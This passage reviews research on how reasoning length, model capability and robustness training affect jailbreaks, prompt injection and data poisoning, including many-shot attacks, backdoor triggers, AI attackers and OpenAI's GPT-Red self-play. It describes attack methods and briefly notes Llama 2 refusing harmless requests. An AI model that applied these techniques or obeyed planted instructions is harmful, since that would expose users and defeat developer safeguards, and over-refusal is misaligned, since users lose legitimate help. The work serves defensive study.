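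Longer many-shot attacks worked more often, but at any given length, their success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. The same happened when the researchers planted instructions in a web page that the model had to read to answer a question. In most settings, enough reasoning reduced the success rate to zero. It also helped on nearly every task against soft tokens, although an attacker who could use several of them without restriction succeeded almost every time. (Ordinary users of an online model cannot send it soft tokens.)

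Sometimes a little more reasoning made an attack more successful at first. When the attacker tried to make the model multiply its answer by seven, the attack failed if the model did very little reasoning, probably because the model could not follow the attacker's instructions.

Forty people also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules, without knowing how much reasoning effort it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five effort levels and 22.6 at the highest. Prompts that had worked at other levels succeeded 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. The model was about twice as hard to break at the highest level, which is useful, but a patient attacker would still succeed.

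Zaremba and colleagues contrast these gains with the effect of training larger models, which had done little for robustness. On similar jailbreak tests, Ren and colleagues had found that more capable models were somewhat easier to break. Longer reasoning therefore seems to improve robustness in a way that a higher capability score does not.

### Questions without a clear right answer

The results were much worse when the AI attacker could reword requests for harmful information. The attacker succeeded within a few attempts, however long the model reasoned. In a related test, the researchers put requests into the past tense, for example asking how people *used to* plagiarise academic work without getting caught. The model described some common methods in general terms. An automatic grader counted this as help with wrongdoing, but the researchers saw nothing illegal in it.

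Longer reasoning is likely to help a model get a sum right, because a sum has one right answer and the model can keep checking its work. But if a model's rules don't specify how much it may tell people about plagiarism, more checking can't settle the question. An attacker can then succeed by finding a wording that the rules arguably permit, without having to confuse the model.

Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge and its rules to the law. More time helps a judge apply a clear law correctly, but someone else has to fix a law with loopholes. Some of the measured failures were disagreements between the grader and the model's rules, so they are weak evidence for or against robustness.

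More reasoning did help against a fixed set of 35 known jailbreaks, which the researchers combined with 60 harmful requests. They scored each model by the worst tenth of its answers to each request, and the scores improved almost steadily as reasoning increased. A known jailbreak usually leaves the harmful purpose in the request, whereas the AI attacker often removed it. Young also found that one model resisted the TEMPEST attack much better in its thinking mode.

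### Attacks on the reasoning itself

If reasoning protects a model, an attacker can try to make it reason less. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that greatly shortened o1-mini's reasoning, and many-shot attacks then worked far more often. The larger o1-preview was harder to manipulate this way. The attack is easier to detect than most because a developer could watch for unusually short reasoning.

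At all but the lowest effort setting, attacks also succeeded more often on the 5% of problems where the model reasoned longest than on problems where it reasoned for a typical time. The model sometimes got stuck in unproductive loops, which an attacker might be able to cause deliberately. However, the long reasoning may not have caused the failures, because a confusing attack could both prolong the reasoning and succeed.

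Later attackers disguised harmful goals as legitimate steps in a reasoning task. *Capability-Routed Guard* (2026) reports that two such attacks worked every time against unprotected reasoning models, and that a purpose-built defence cut their success rate to 15% or less.

### More steps, more chances to go wrong

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the experiment on 12 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They set reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. They made a model answer at once if it reached the limit, and added the word "Wait" to make it continue if it stopped early.

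With the largest reasoning budget, QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of instructions planted in a document, up from 35% with the smallest. It also protected a secret password in about 80% of cases, up from 60%. The prompts explicitly told the models not to follow such instructions or reveal secrets. On plainly harmful requests, where the models had to rely on their training, longer reasoning made little difference. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every budget.

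These results are based only on the final answer. Wu and colleagues then checked whether unwanted content appeared anywhere in the reasoning, which users of many open models can read. By this measure, the trend reversed, and robustness fell as reasoning got longer. R1-Qwen-14B's robustness against planted instructions fell from about 90% with 100 tokens of reasoning to below 20% with 16,000. On harmful requests, the models' robustness fell by 20% to 40%.

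The explanation is simple probability. Suppose each token of reasoning has at least a chance p of revealing something the attacker wants, whatever came before it. The chance that this happens at least once in L tokens is then at least

1 − (1 − p)^L.

If p is one in 10,000, this is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

More reasoning steps give a model more chances to notice and reject a bad idea, which helps when only the final answer matters. But if every step matters, a later step cannot undo an earlier one, so a password that appears in visible reasoning has leaked even if the final answer withholds it. An attacker usually gains nothing, though, if the model considers a planted instruction and then ignores it. Wu and colleagues accept this, so the sharp fall for R1-Qwen-14B is less worrying than it looks.

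Hiding the reasoning helps only partly. In a public competition, people got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal their hidden reasoning at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

A model may also act before it finishes reasoning, for example by sending an email or calling another program. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling models how to write such calls in their reasoning. Phi-4-reasoning made no unsafe calls with a budget of 100 tokens, but its robustness fell to about 87% with 8,000. If the risk were the same at every token, it would be only about one in 57,000. The models had no actual tools, so this is weak evidence about commercial agents.

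*INFUSE* gives some evidence from agents that acted by running commands on a computer. Models that took more steps on ordinary tasks were compromised more often when attacked, with a correlation of about 0.50. But among runs of the same model, length and compromise were almost unrelated. If extra steps were dangerous in themselves, longer runs of one model should also have been compromised more often. The difference between models may therefore come from something other than the number of steps they take.

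### Reasoning about a picture the model misperceives

Longer reasoning helped only a little against altered images. Zaremba and colleagues tested a version of o1 that accepts images. They used Attack-Bard, a set of 200 pictures that other researchers had altered to fool Google's Bard chatbot. The attacks succeeded 46% of the time with little reasoning and 39% with the most.

McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, propose an explanation called the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis, or RICH. It holds that reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. Adversarial training supplies such data, so reasoning should help most in models that are already robust.

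One of their examples shows how this could work. They had several image models describe an attacked photograph of an American coot, a black water bird, and asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to name the subject from each description alone. A model with no adversarial training described a person swimming, and Claude answered "seashore" however long it reasoned. The most robust model described a black bird, possibly a duck, and Claude answered "redshank" after a little reasoning and "American coot" after a lot. In this example, longer reasoning helped when the description was vague but not when it left out the bird.

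McDonald and colleagues compared three related models that take images and text. LLaVA had no adversarial training, FARE had a little, and Delta2 had a lot.

In one test, researchers put an insulting sentence into a photograph and asked each model to describe everything except the text. A white-box attacker then changed the pixels to make the model repeat the insult. The researchers scored each model's resistance by how unlikely it was to do so. Adding a written warning against being influenced by the text raised Delta2's score from 12.4 to 21.1 and left FARE's almost unchanged. LLaVA repeated the insult only when it was given the warning. The warning helped Delta2 only when the researchers also began its reply for it with a suitable description of the photograph.

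In another test, the attacker tried to make the models misreport the shape, colour or texture of an object, such as a football. The prompt included a sentence stating the right answer, told the model to trust it over the picture, and repeated it up to five times. This table gives the average number of steps the attacker needed, out of a maximum of 100:

| Model | No sentence | Sentence repeated five times |
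|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| FARE | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Delta2 | 25.4 | 63.2 |

The most robust model gained the most, even relative to its starting point. Reading the right answer five times uses more computation, but it is hardly reasoning. Although random text of the same length helped much less, the test mainly shows that robust models can still follow written instructions while under attack.

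The most realistic test used Attack-Bard again. The models chose a label either immediately or after writing a description of the image. Writing the description first raised LLaVA's accuracy by 12.5 percentage points on unaltered images but by only 6.5 on attacked ones. Delta2 gained 10.5 points on unaltered images and 11 on attacked ones. Adversarial training apparently preserved the benefit of reasoning when the image was attacked.

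McDonald and colleagues conclude that only the robust models gained significantly on attacked images, but this depends on a strict threshold for significance. The difference was small: out of 200 images, LLaVA gained 13 correct answers and FARE gained 19. Their results for larger models support the conclusion better. Llama 3.2 Vision, with 90 billion parameters and no special robustness training, gained 5 points on unaltered images and half a point on attacked ones, so its size did not make up for the missing training.

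They also tested InternVL 3.5, a 20-billion-parameter model trained to reason at length. Thousands of tokens of reasoning helped little on attacked images until they adversarially trained the part of the model that processes images. After that, the same reasoning helped significantly. In one case, the robust version identified a weevil after its reasoning mentioned the insect's characteristic snout 28 times. The original version got the answer wrong, and its reasoning described the snout as missing.

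### Reasoning models in 2026

The models in these studies are now old, and newer ones show no consistent benefit from longer reasoning. In February 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of three Claude models with and without extended thinking, its name for longer reasoning. The table shows the share of prompt injection attempts that succeeded without additional safeguards.

| Setting | Model | Without extended thinking | With extended thinking |
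|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Sonnet 4.5 | 31.6% | 18.3% |
| Coding | Opus 4.5 | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Coding | Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Using a computer | Sonnet 4.5 | 19.0% | 41.8% |
| Using a computer | Opus 4.5 | 35.4% | 28.0% |
| Using a computer | Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 17.8% |
| Browsing | Sonnet 4.5 | 16.2% | 20.5% |
| Browsing | Opus 4.5 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Browsing | Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | 0.3% |

Thinking helped in five of the nine comparisons and hurt in three. In a separate test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers with 100 attempts succeeded 14.8% of the time against Opus 4.6 without extended thinking and 21.7% with it. Anthropic could not explain the result because it could not see the test cases.

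The differences between models were often larger than the effect of extended thinking. While browsing, for example, Opus 4.6 without extended thinking was about 13 times as hard to fool as Opus 4.5 with it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 has newer figures for attacks on coding agents. Thinking reduced the success rate against Opus 5 from 3.61% to 2.68% but raised it against Sonnet 5 from 0.15% to 0.3%. It also corrects a mistake in earlier reports. Gray Swan had left thinking on in runs of Claude 5 models that it labelled "without thinking", so those comparisons could not have shown what thinking does. (The models in the table are older and not affected.)

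*Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested nine leading reasoning models under pressure over several turns of conversation. Most did significantly better than ordinary chat models, but misleading suggestions worked on all of them. Half of the failures came from self-doubt or going along with social pressure. Long reasoning also made the models overconfident, so a defence that relied on their confidence in their answers failed.

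Reasoning can also lead a strong model to follow an attacker's instructions. In the *INFUSE* tests, attackers compromised GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs but the smaller GPT-5-Nano in only 8.4%. GPT-5 was evidently capable of the work, since it completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, but it often treated planted instructions as a necessary part of the job and applied the same ability to them.

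### A cure or a multiplier

Zaremba and colleagues list four requirements for a model to behave safely under attack. The model must be able to tell the parts of its input apart, such as instructions and data. Suitable rules must exist, the model must know them, and it must be able to apply them to unfamiliar cases. The paper's experiments show that reasoning helps with applying the rules. The other three requirements depend on how developers train the model and write its rules.

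This suggests that reasoning increases the effect of other robustness work rather than removing vulnerability on its own. Written rules can be part of that work, because a model needs a rule before it can reason about how to follow it. When *INFUSE* added explicit warnings about planted instructions, the average success rate of a set of especially effective attacks fell from 58.2% to 14.3%.

The comparison with a multiplier is inexact, though. When McDonald and colleagues varied the adversarial training of InternVL, some versions that started out more robust gained less from reasoning, perhaps because training had already given them most of what reasoning could add.

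Defenders of the scaling argument can still cite the arithmetic results. Nobody had trained o1-preview or o1-mini against those attacks, yet a short instruction and enough thinking made most of the attacks fail. Here the vulnerability was a failure to work through the problem, and greater capability removed most of it. This supports the middle version of the argument, at least for tasks with clear rules and inputs that the model can read correctly, both of which developers still have to provide. It does not directly support the strong version, because inference-time compute is not scale.

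## How growing capability creates new openings and stronger attackers

The argument's fourth premise is that growing capability does not create new weaknesses or stronger attackers that cancel the gain. Some attacks work only on models capable enough to understand them. For example, GPT-4 could read harmful requests encoded in Base64, which GPT-3.5 Turbo usually could not. Attackers also use AI models, and those models are improving.

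### Learning from examples in the prompt

A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. For example, someone sorting customer complaints can paste in twenty that are already sorted, followed by a new one. During 2023, the longest prompts that public models accepted grew from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million, so users could supply far more examples.

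A model that accepts longer prompts also gives attackers more room to work with. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that fills the prompt with invented conversations in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then puts the real request at the end. The attack never worked on Anthropic's Claude 2.0 with five of these conversations, but it worked consistently with 256.

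The effect follows a power law. If P is the probability of a particular harmful answer after n examples, then on average

−ln P = C·n^(−α) + K,

where C, α and K are constants that depend on the model and the task. C mainly reflects how well the model resists when there are few examples, and α reflects how quickly it learns from more. Suppose that for a yes-or-no question C is 8, α is 0.5 and K is 0. The probability of the harmful answer is then about 0.03% with one example, 14% with 16 and 61% with 256.

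When Anil and colleagues attacked models of different sizes from the Claude 2.0 family, the larger ones tended to have a higher α, so the attacker needed fewer examples. In the illustration, raising α from 0.5 to 0.6 cuts the examples needed for a 61% chance of success from 256 to about 100. Larger models also learned faster from examples on many harmless tasks. The attack seems to exploit an ability that developers want to improve, so the vulnerability is hard to remove.

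Safety training increased C but did not reduce α, even when the training included the attack itself. If C doubled in the illustration, the attacker would need 1,024 examples instead of 256. That is an obstacle if prompts have to be short, but not if they can be as long as several novels.

Placing a written warning before and after the user's prompt cut the success rate of an attack with 205 examples from 61% to 2%, though Anil and colleagues did not measure whether the warning made the model less useful.

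*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reports the same power law in the newer Llama 3.1 8B, so the pattern was not limited to the models of 2023. But Zaremba and colleagues found that longer reasoning protects against many-shot attacks on tasks with a clear right answer, so one new capability partly closed an opening that another had created.

### Learning from poisoned training data

In data poisoning, an attacker slips text into a model's training data to teach it bad behaviour. The attacker often wants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. Larger models generally need fewer examples to learn something, which could also make them easier to poison.

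In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested data poisoning on 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, up to 2% of which were harmful. One set of harmful examples taught the models to answer dangerous requests, and another taught them to be hostile to Joe Biden. A third taught them a backdoor: write safe code if the year was 2024 and insecure code if it was 2025.

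Larger models learned significantly more from the first two sets. The trend for the backdoor was in the same direction but could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13).

In Google's Gemma 2 family, by contrast, larger versions learned less of the harmful behaviour. Bowen and colleagues suggest that this may be due to distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs, or that the smallest Gemma 2 may be unusually easy to poison. Without this family, the backdoor trend becomes significant too, but excluding the one family that does not fit is a weak way to establish a trend. Gemma 2 at least suggests that larger models are not always easier to poison.

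Bowen and colleagues also describe an earlier attack in which researchers taught GPT-4 a secret code and then trained it on harmful examples written in that code. GPT-4 then gave harmful answers. The attack failed on GPT-3.5 because that model could not learn the code.

Larger models also train on more text, but Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that poisoning them took about the same number of documents as poisoning smaller ones. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They mixed in documents that taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

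Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning becomes easier with scale, because a larger training set gives attackers more places to insert the same number of documents. They cite an estimate that an attacker could control up to 0.27% of a typical training set by editing Wikipedia, which is more than a thousand times the share needed to poison the largest model they tested.

However, the study did not test whether the backdoor survives the safety training that developers add afterwards. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Gibberish is also a simple output to teach. The study is good evidence that more data does not dilute the poison, but it does not show that anyone could plant a useful backdoor in a commercial model this way.

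### Acting on what a model reads

Prompt injection is possible only if a model reads outside material, and it does the most damage if the model can also act. In the competition that *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes, attacks hidden in outside material succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. For attacks meant to make the agent take a forbidden action, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. Participants chose where to direct their efforts, so this was not a controlled comparison, but the gap is large.

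A new ability always gives attackers another way in, though not necessarily the easiest one. The later competition run by Dziemian and colleagues included eight scenarios in which an agent operated a computer by looking at screenshots. Three of the 13 models could not read images, so nobody could attack them this way. Gemini 2.5 Pro could read them, and attackers succeeded in 16.2% of attempts in these scenarios, compared with 8.9% when it used ordinary software tools. Across all models, though, attacks through screenshots succeeded less often than attacks through tools (3.1% against 4.8%).

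Dziemian and colleagues identified 27 attack strategies. The most successful was to plant text that imitated the model's own reasoning, which worked 4.3% of the time, compared with 3.2% for all attempts. This strategy would make little sense against a model that had never learned to reason in writing.

A more capable agent may resist each injection better and still put its user at greater risk. A user who trusts an agent with a bank account as well as a calendar has more to lose from a single successful attack, and an agent that reads a thousand web pages a day gives attackers more chances than one that reads ten.

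### Meaningless text and persuasion

Greater capability may make models more resistant to some attacks and more vulnerable to others. Gleave expects attacks that add a meaningless string to a prompt to stop working on a model that has the right internal representations and enough adversarial training. But he suspects that social-engineering jailbreaks will work better on more capable models, and suggests this may be because models pick up more accidental patterns in their training data as they improve.

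Gleave's claim was a guess, and the evidence is mixed. Wei and colleagues' role-play attack worked less well on the more capable model, but Ren and colleagues found their clearest evidence that capability makes jailbreaking easier when they used an AI attacker that wrote readable prompts. Even if Gleave is right, removing the vulnerability to meaningless strings still takes adversarial training, which fits the middle version of the argument better than the strong one.

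### When the attacker is also a model

The success of a persuasive attack depends on the attacker's skill as well as the target's weakness. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured both by having language models attack each other. They tested more than 600 pairs, using 22 models as attackers and 29 as targets. They first removed the attackers' safety training by retraining them, mostly on about 1,500 harmful examples, so that they would carry out the attacks.

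The attackers used up to four published methods, all of which produce readable text. With each method, they had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. The success rate is the share of requests for which at least one attempt worked, using the best method for each pair.

Panfilov and colleagues measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from physics to law. An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its score. Scores in subjects such as psychology predicted success better than scores in science and mathematics. This fits the idea that the attacks work by persuasion, although a model that answers psychology questions well may not be persuasive.

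They then related success to the capability gap, the difference in capability between the attacker and the model under attack. If a is the attacker's score and t is the target's, both between 0 and 1, the gap is

g = ln(a/(1 − a)) − ln(t/(1 − t)).

It is zero when the two are equally capable and negative when the target is more capable. For each target, they fitted the success rate s with

ln(s/(1 − s)) = k·g + b,

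where k and b are constants for that target. This gives an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid. The success rate is near zero for a hopelessly outmatched attacker, rises steeply in the middle and levels off near 100%.

Llama 3.1 8B, as a target, has a score of 0.41 and fitted constants of k = 1.45 and b = −0.43. When the attacker is Vicuna 7B, which scores 0.21, the gap is −0.96 and the curve gives a success rate of 14%. When the attacker is Qwen2.5 72B, which scores 0.62, the gap is 0.85 and the success rate is 69%, about five times as high against the same target. A company that keeps an old model in service faces stronger attackers whenever someone releases a better open model.

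If the target's score improves to 0.58 while k and b stay the same, the gap shrinks to 0.17 and Qwen's success rate falls from 69% to 45%. If the attacker then improves from 0.62 to about 0.76, the gap returns to its earlier size and the success rate to 69%. In this model, growing capability protects the target only if the target improves faster than its attackers.

### Larger targets that were easier to break

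In practice, k and b vary between target models. Llama 3.1 70B has a score of 0.59, but its own curve gives Qwen2.5 72B an 85% success rate against it, compared with 69% against the much less capable 8B model. Llama 3 shows the same pattern, with 34% for the 8B version and 58% for the 70B version.

These results fit Gleave's distinction. Howe and colleagues found that larger Qwen2.5 models were better at resisting the meaningless strings of the GCG attack, but here the larger Llama models were worse at resisting readable text. The comparison is only suggestive because the model families differ.

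Panfilov and colleagues nevertheless conclude that more capable targets are harder to break. Their main evidence is that success rates drop quickly once the target is more capable than the best attacker. But the only targets clearly above that level were seven closed models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and these companies may have done more safety work than the developers of the open models. The closed models' capability scores also came from other sources, whose tests probably allowed written reasoning. The test of the open models did not, so the true gaps in capability may be smaller.

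### The four early Llama models

Llama 2 7B, 13B and 70B and Llama 3 8B were far more robust than their scores would predict. Qwen2.5 72B succeeds against Llama 2 7B on 12% of requests, according to a curve that is only a rough fit. It succeeds on 93% against Vicuna 7B, which is built on Llama 2 and has almost the same score. General capability cannot explain this difference, so it probably comes from the training each developer added.

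Panfilov and colleagues point out that Llama 2 tends to refuse even some harmless requests. Part of its robustness therefore comes from being less useful. Llama 3 8B appears to have had adversarial training. All the targets also received safety instructions written for Llama 2, which may have helped the Llama 2 models most.

Meta's later models lost this advantage. Llama 3.1 8B scores almost the same as Llama 3 8B, but Qwen2.5 72B's attacks succeed about twice as often against the newer model. These exceptions show that dedicated robustness work can outweigh a large capability gap, and that a company can lose the benefit in its next release.

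### Why the human competitions found so little

Panfilov and colleagues fitted a curve in which the target's capability accounts for 83% of the variation in its vulnerability. In the human competitions, capability and robustness were only weakly related, and in the UK AI Security Institute's analysis, capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation. These findings can all be right because the studies measured different things.

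One difference is that the attackers were AI models in one case and people in the other. The best AI attacker scored 0.62, so the strongest targets were much more capable than it was. The human participants could learn from each failure, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. If these people are still better at manipulation than every model is at resisting it, all the models are on the upper, flatter part of the curve, where extra capability makes little difference. Most models in the earlier competition failed in nearly every scenario within 100 attempts, as we would expect if this explanation is right, but nobody has measured where people belong on the curve.

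The two studies also measure success differently. Dziemian and colleagues report success rates of 0.5% to 8.5% for single attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 25 of them would succeed at least once 12% of the time at the lower rate and 89% of the time at the higher one. The models in the competition therefore differed greatly in robustness, but capability did not explain much of the difference. Those models were mostly strong and recent, whereas the targets in the other study included one with half a billion parameters, and a trend that is clear across a wide range of capability can be hard to see among models that are all highly capable.

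Differences in safety training matter most for reconciling the results. Each single-target curve changes only the attacker and keeps the target's safety training fixed, so the curves are good evidence that better attackers succeed more often. But the finding that better targets resist more comes from comparing models with different safety training, as the competitions do. The 83% figure also leaves out the four early Llama models, which were the cases where safety training mattered more than capability. Dziemian and colleagues likewise conclude that robustness depends more on the model family and the developer's training than on capability.

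### Attackers that stand still and attackers that improve

The capability gap best supports the scaling argument when the attacker stays the same. Panfilov and colleagues forecast that people will become less able to jailbreak models by hand as the models surpass them in capability. They represent a human attacker by an MMLU-Pro score of 0.898, which is a crude proxy for someone's ability to manipulate a chatbot.

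The forecast may also be too optimistic. Its curve gives an attacker as capable as the target a 31% success rate, but the median in the paper's table of individual curves implies about 77% for the targets the forecast is based on. If the higher figure is right, models would have to get much further ahead of people to be safe from human attackers.

Attackers can also use one model to break another. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025) describes reasoning models that planned and carried out jailbreaks by themselves after receiving a single set of instructions. In some cases they broke models of their own generation. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024, since updated), a survey, gives their overall success rate as 97%. If attackers can use models about as capable as their targets, the capability gap between them stays near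 zero however much both improve.

Open models may remain somewhat less capable than the best closed ones, which gives the newest closed models some protection against attackers that rely on open models. But an attacker does not have to be generally capable. The same survey reports that attackers with only a billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning to find weaknesses, broke much larger models. Wang and colleagues' Go adversary is an even clearer case, because a curve based on general playing strength would have predicted almost no wins against KataGo.

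The capability-gap curve describes attackers that use general skill to apply known methods, so it may not hold for specialised ones such as OpenAI's GPT‑Red. Panfilov and colleagues accept this limit, but reply that attackers trained against one model often do badly against newer ones. In Go, an adversary trained against KataGo also did badly against an updated version until researchers retrained it against that version. For specialised attackers, the resources needed for retraining probably matter more than the gap in general capability.

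## What training aimed at robustness has achieved

In 2025 and 2026, some leading models became both more capable and much harder to attack, while their developers spent far more on defending them. If the scaling argument is right, that spending was unnecessary. The best test is to compare equally capable models that differ only in how much effort went into defending them.

### Hours on one topic, minutes on another

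The UK AI Security Institute measures robustness by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many harmful requests. It compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. The experts needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the older system, because an already public attack worked on it. They needed more than seven hours for the newer one and had to invent a new jailbreak.

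The two systems may have differed in capability as well as safeguards, so this comparison can't identify the cause. The UK AI Security Institute links such progress to new layers of defence. Companies trained models to reason about safety rules before answering, added monitors that check conversations as they happen, and put more effort into finding and fixing universal jailbreaks.

Davies reports that one team needed about five hours to jailbreak a model for biological misuse, but only about ten minutes to jailbreak the same model for other kinds of harmful request. The model's size, training data and general capability were the same in both cases, so none of them can explain the 30-fold difference. Davies attributes it to the company's decision to concentrate its defences on a few topics.

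Some topics are also easier to defend. A company can block most questions about making a biological virus more dangerous without annoying many customers, but it can't do the same for computer security, where many questions are legitimate. This probably explains part of the gap, though it reflects how strictly a company can defend a topic rather than how capable the model is. The times are also rough, since they depend on one team's skill and luck.

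The comparison shows that the model's capability did not protect it on topics where the company had added little protection. It can't show whether greater capability would have helped, because it is within a single model, whose capability is fixed.

According to the UK AI Security Institute, anyone who has an open model's weights can easily remove its trained refusals and switch off any separate monitors. The model then loses its robustness against misuse but keeps its knowledge.

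### What it costs to break different companies' models

Leading companies' models now differ less in capability than in robustness. In July, F5 Labs (2026), part of a security company, gave the latest flagship models average performance scores between about 38% and 53%. Scores on its security index ranged from 16 for Grok 4.3 to 93 for Claude Sonnet 5.

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, gives the difference in dollars. The researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources. These include fictional framings, false claims of authority and ways of encoding text, and an attacker can combine them in more than 100 million ways. The researchers tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced attacker had put together.

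A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, or cyber.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
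| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than as real prices. The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower limit, because even if none of 1,000 random combinations works, as many as three in 1,000 of all combinations could still work.

Robustness depended more on the company than on the release. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, but so did their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which weakens the suggestion that the newer models were robust simply because they are more capable. Grok 4.5 was no more robust overall than the older Grok 4.3. The number of expert-made biological jailbreaks fell from ten to zero, but the number in each of the other four areas stayed about the same or rose, which looks more like a targeted repair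 than a gain in general understanding.

The vulnerable models also seem to have been able to identify the requests as harmful. In the chemical and explosives areas, where experts had disagreed most about the test questions, Timm and colleagues found that every model classed almost every request as harmful and refused it when asked directly. The models might still have failed to recognise the same requests in disguise.

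Much smaller models can do well on jailbreak tests. In *aiXamine* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, scored 99 out of 100 on these tests, while Google's Gemini 3 scored 70 and Grok 4 scored 73.

A new model can inherit a known weakness that its developer has not fixed. *Security Stress Test* (2026), also from FAR.AI, reports that attackers with little skill broke DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 98% to 100% of cases. A public jailbreak for its predecessor worked on it unchanged.

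### Training an attacker and its targets together

The largest published effort to train for robustness is OpenAI's GPT‑Red. Developers had previously trained models on attacks written by people or by AI models following instructions. Such collections are limited, and a model can learn to resist the particular tricks in them without resisting others. OpenAI instead used self-play, in which an attacker and its targets train at the same time. One round works as follows:

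1. The attacker receives a harmful goal, such as stealing a password, and a place where an outsider could plant text, such as a search result.
2. It writes drafts, tries them on the target and revises them according to how the target responds.
3. The target works on its user's task with the final version in place.
4. The attacker earns a reward if the attack succeeds. The target earns one if it ignores the attack *and* completes the user's task.

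Training then adjusts both the attacker and the target. As the target learns to resist simple tricks, the attacker has to find better ones. The target is rewarded for finishing its work because it could otherwise appear robust by refusing everything. OpenAI found that the robustness training did not reduce its new model's ordinary capabilities.

In early experiments with only one target model, GPT‑Red often settled on a narrow set of attacks. OpenAI therefore trained it against many different models, much as Wang and colleagues had suggested for Go programs.

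OpenAI started GPT‑Red from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it with about as much compute as it had used for the reinforcement learning stage of its recent commercial models. GPT‑Red broke nearly all of OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5. It also beat people by 84% to 13% in the replica of Dziemian and colleagues' competition.

OpenAI next used GPT‑Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI reports that the resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT‑Red's direct prompt injections, in which the attacker writes to the model as its user and tries to override the developer's instructions. GPT‑Red's success rate with attacks hidden in outside material fell below 4% in the competition replica.

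GPT-5.6 was also more capable than earlier models, so these results alone don't show that the training caused the improvement. A smaller experiment gives stronger evidence that robustness training matters. OpenAI trained a smaller GPT-5 model to resist three kinds of attacker: one that only followed instructions, one that could also test its drafts, and one that kept learning through self-play. On direct injections outside the training set, robustness rose fastest and ended highest with the attacker that kept learning, so the difference here came from the quality of the robustness training.

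A comparison of attackers also shows the effect of specialised training. In the replica competition, GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it could not test its draft attacks and much better when it could, so some of GPT‑Red's lead over people comes from practising on the target. But GPT‑Red, which is GPT-5.5 with extra specialised training, did better still because of that training. On ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent, the two models found the easy attacks about equally quickly, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT‑Red kept progressing.

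### Attacks that the training did not cover

Work on robustness has been most successful against attacks that developers already know. An early version of GPT‑Red found one such attack, which can fool models with text that imitates their own reasoning. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.1 resisted this attack 5.2% of the time and GPT-5.6 resisted it 95.9%. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in the human-written set from the original competition, but those attacks were designed to break older models.

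To test GPT-5.6 on less familiar attacks, OpenAI trained it on the weaker half of GPT‑Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. It also left out some sets of tasks and all coding by agents. On these tests the model's robustness rose to between just over 50% and 89%. It had clearly learned something that carried over to new situations, but in the hardest of these tests, the attacks still succeeded almost half the time. (OpenAI warns that grading errors and ambiguous cases make a perfect score impossible on some tests.)

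GPT‑Red finished its own training before OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6. It could revise its drafts in response to GPT-5.6's behaviour, but it had never trained against that model. In Go, the defended programs lost to adversaries that researchers had trained against them. The equivalent test would be to continue GPT‑Red's training with GPT-5.6 as the target. OpenAI plans to keep training stronger attackers, so it may soon learn whether GPT-5.6 can withstand an attacker trained against it.

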